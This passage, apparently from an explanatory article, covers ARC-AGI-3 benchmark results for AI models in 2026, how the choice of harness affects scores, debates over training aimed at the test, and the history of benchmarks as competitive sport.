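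People solved all the games, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In a further test, the foundation examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one game in which Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action how to turn a container and how to pour paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy a target picture. In another game, which was about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5's knowledge of many other games led it to mistake the game for *Breakout*, the old arcade game with a paddle and bricks.

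### The rise in scores during 2026

Scores stayed near zero through the spring and then rose quickly. The table combines results from ARC Prize with figures from OpenAI, The Decoder, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The last column shows results for models using their makers' features for keeping earlier reasoning.

| Model | ARC Prize's own set-up | With the maker's memory features |
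|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The results for the last three models come from the foundation's 4 December announcement, as Faisal reports it. In these results, the models' ranking depends on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 led when all the models used ARC Prize's own set-up.

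The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that the testers can't read, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. GPT-6 Astra's two best scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. ARC Prize paid about $26,100 for the first of these runs and about $17,300 for the second.

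OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. That harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

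Chollet's reply follows from his 2019 argument. He ruled out any harness that was designed for the test or contains knowledge of the test's format. He said general settings that every customer can use are acceptable if the testers report them and their cost, although differences between companies' settings make comparisons less equal.

An experiment with Duke University shows why he excludes harnesses designed for the test. Using a harness that people had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game those people knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The people who wrote the harness had done the learning. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is different, because the memory features were general and the test games were not public. That score is good evidence of what a customer could get from the product, but the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

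### More general, or better at the test

One argument for a real gain in general ability is how Astra played. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening and plan. Opus 4.7 missed this step in the painting game. Astra was also a general model that OpenAI sold for programming, research and office work, whereas KataGo can only play Go.

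OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that scores had no room left to improve. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation's statement that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that evidence that Astra was AGI was lacking.

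Sceptics can point out that ARC-AGI-3 has become a training target. All four major American laboratories were already reporting ARC scores for their models in 2025. The foundation keeps its test games hidden so that companies cannot train on the answers, but the public games show what kind of puzzle to expect. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and reward a model for exploring them well.

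*ARC Prize 2025* had already warned of overfitting that depends on a model's knowledge. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the ability it is meant to measure. The foundation had found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours or that the puzzle came from ARC. Its training data had evidently included a great deal of ARC material.

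Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some independent evidence about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on. The results also aren't evidence about Astra, which came out later.

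Both readings are probably true in part. Training on many invented games could teach a model to explore and test its guesses, which is a more general skill than knowing any of the games. It is unclear how far that skill extends. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, it scored above 90% on both older ARC tests but only 7.8% on the new one. With better memory it scored 38.3%, still far below its scores on the older tests, so those scores were a poor predictor of how it would do on the new one.

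Chollet's formula gives another reason for caution. Its denominator includes what a model learned beforehand from similar games, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions the model takes during a game, and outsiders don't know how much it had already learned. In the earlier example, learner B would look as efficient as A if the testers started counting after most of B's training was over. The score shows that Astra now learns these games in few actions, but its efficiency in Chollet's full sense remains unknown.

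*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. This doesn't contradict the ARC results, because a job requires particular skills as well as the ability to learn, but it is evidence against treating a perfect ARC score as a measure of general usefulness.

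### Contests as sport

McCarthy complained that competition had turned computer chess into a sport. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) make a similar criticism of machine learning as a whole. They define a sport as a community competing for recognition under standard rules, and trace how shared test data, known as benchmarks, came to be used for such competition.

The history of shared tests begins around 1960, when several laboratories were working on programs that read handwriting, but each tested its method on its own samples. W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs had 50 people write the 26 letters and ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got only 19.6% on this set. Without a shared test, researchers would have had no easy way to discover the difference.

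Highleyman sent the cards to anyone who asked, warning that a proper standard should be far more complete, but researchers used them as a standard anyway. Orr and Kang argue that data sets often become benchmarks because they are available and others have used them, and that people then forget how arbitrary they were. In the 1980s American government funding made shared tests a formal requirement, and in the 2000s Netflix offered a million dollars for the program that best predicted film ratings on its data.

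A model can improve its score by exploiting patterns in the data without getting better at the task, and readers can't tell from the score alone which has happened. Orr and Kang also object to large claims based on narrow tests. Even a benchmark with "general" in its name contains only the examples that somebody chose.

ARC is more carefully designed than most of the benchmarks they describe, with hidden games, human players for comparison and a penalty for brute force. It also fits their definition of a sport, with leaderboards, prizes of nearly $1 million in 2026, and 8,466 teams in that year's two contests, by Faisal's figures. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25%, from 24.03% a year earlier. IBM never fully published Deep Blue's methods, but ARC's organisers require winners to publish theirs, so other researchers can at least find out whether a method is general or made for the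 puzzles.

Each time a test has become saturated, the foundation has made a new one. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. The first scores will be the most informative, because they will come from models whose developers have not yet seen what the new tasks look like.
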